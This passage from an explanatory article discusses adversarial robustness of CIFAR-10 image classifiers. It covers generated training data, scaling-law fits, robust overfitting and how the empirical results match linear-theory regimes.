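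With generated data, training for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%, again without early stopping. A larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs reached 75.0%. These figures are for AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is stronger than the attack in the table. Robust overfitting therefore depends on the training data as well as the network, and may not appear even after very long training.

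The generators are trained on CIFAR-10, so 50 million generated images are not equivalent to 50 million new photographs. In linear regression, generated data could not improve the direction of the estimate and helped only by adding shrinkage. An image generator also adds assumptions about how images vary, which a classifier might not learn from the original 50,000. Generated images make it much harder for the classifier to memorise individual examples, too. Neither experiment separates these two effects.

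### Scaling the model and the data

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the gains from more data compare with those from more parameters. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and in most runs each image appeared only once. They then fitted the test loss, a mixture of standard and adversarial loss, with a formula of the form

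loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E.

The first term falls as the network grows, the second falls with more images, and E is what remains with unlimited resources.

With high-quality images, a larger computing budget is best spent by increasing p and n at about the same rate. With low-quality images, extra data help less, so more of the budget should go to the network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also stresses data quality in its review of earlier work, and notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

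Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from the formula that earlier CIFAR-10 models were too large for their training budgets. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.6% robust accuracy. The previous best network of the same type, with 267 million parameters, had reached 70.7%.

The larger network in this comparison was trained on fewer images, so the result does not show that extra parameters hurt robustness. When Wu and colleagues enlarged their transformer and kept the number of epochs at 2,000, robust accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.2%. The harm that Hassani and Javanmard found from extra random features does not appear in these experiments, which use much more data and train every layer.

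In their largest run, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples and reached 73.7% robust accuracy. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

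Part of the remaining error arises because the attack can change what an image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and by their answers, 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Excluding such images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. It also raises average human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the network did. The study is small, but the result resembles the linear case, where attacks cause errors that no amount of data can remove only when they can change the true label.

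In Bunzel's July 2026 survey, the best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.3%, only slightly above the results of 2024 and 2025. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model.

### Matching the evidence to a regime

Using p/n in place of d/n gives the wrong prediction for networks trained on the original data. A WideResNet-94-16 has about 7,300 parameters per CIFAR-10 image, and at that ratio the linear theory predicts a model no better than a constant answer, which would be right for 10% of CIFAR-10 images. But the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained without generated data, which also has far more parameters than training images, reached 57% accuracy under attack.

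The input ratio d/n fails in the other direction. At 16 samples per coordinate, linear theory predicts little overfitting and only a small gain from more data. Robust overfitting and the large effect of generated images contradict these predictions. The difficulty of the task also matters, even when n and d stay the same. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and Wu and colleagues reached only 44.1% robust accuracy on it, compared with 75.0% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel finds that robust networks lose an average of about 14 percentage points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 8 on CIFAR-10, relative to ordinary networks of the same architecture.

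The proportional regime qualitatively best matches training on the original images. In that regime, a model can learn something useful and still lose robustness by fitting the training data too closely, and both regularisation and more data help. For this match to hold, the quantity that plays the role of d would have to be comparable to the sample size. That quantity probably depends on the intrinsic dimension of the images and the complexity of a robust decision rule, and neither the pixel count nor the parameter count measures it.

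Networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images behave more like models in the low-dimensional regime. Longer training helps, and error falls gradually towards a positive floor. The match is only partial, because generated images are not independent samples from the true distribution and the floor is extrapolated from a fitted formula.

No theorem described here establishes this interpretation for deep networks. Lazy networks stay close to a linear model, and random-features models never change their first layer. Vilucchio and colleagues say the important next step for their theory is feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representation to the task. A network that learns features can change how many directions matter during training, so any ratio fixed in advance may be insufficient to predict its robustness.
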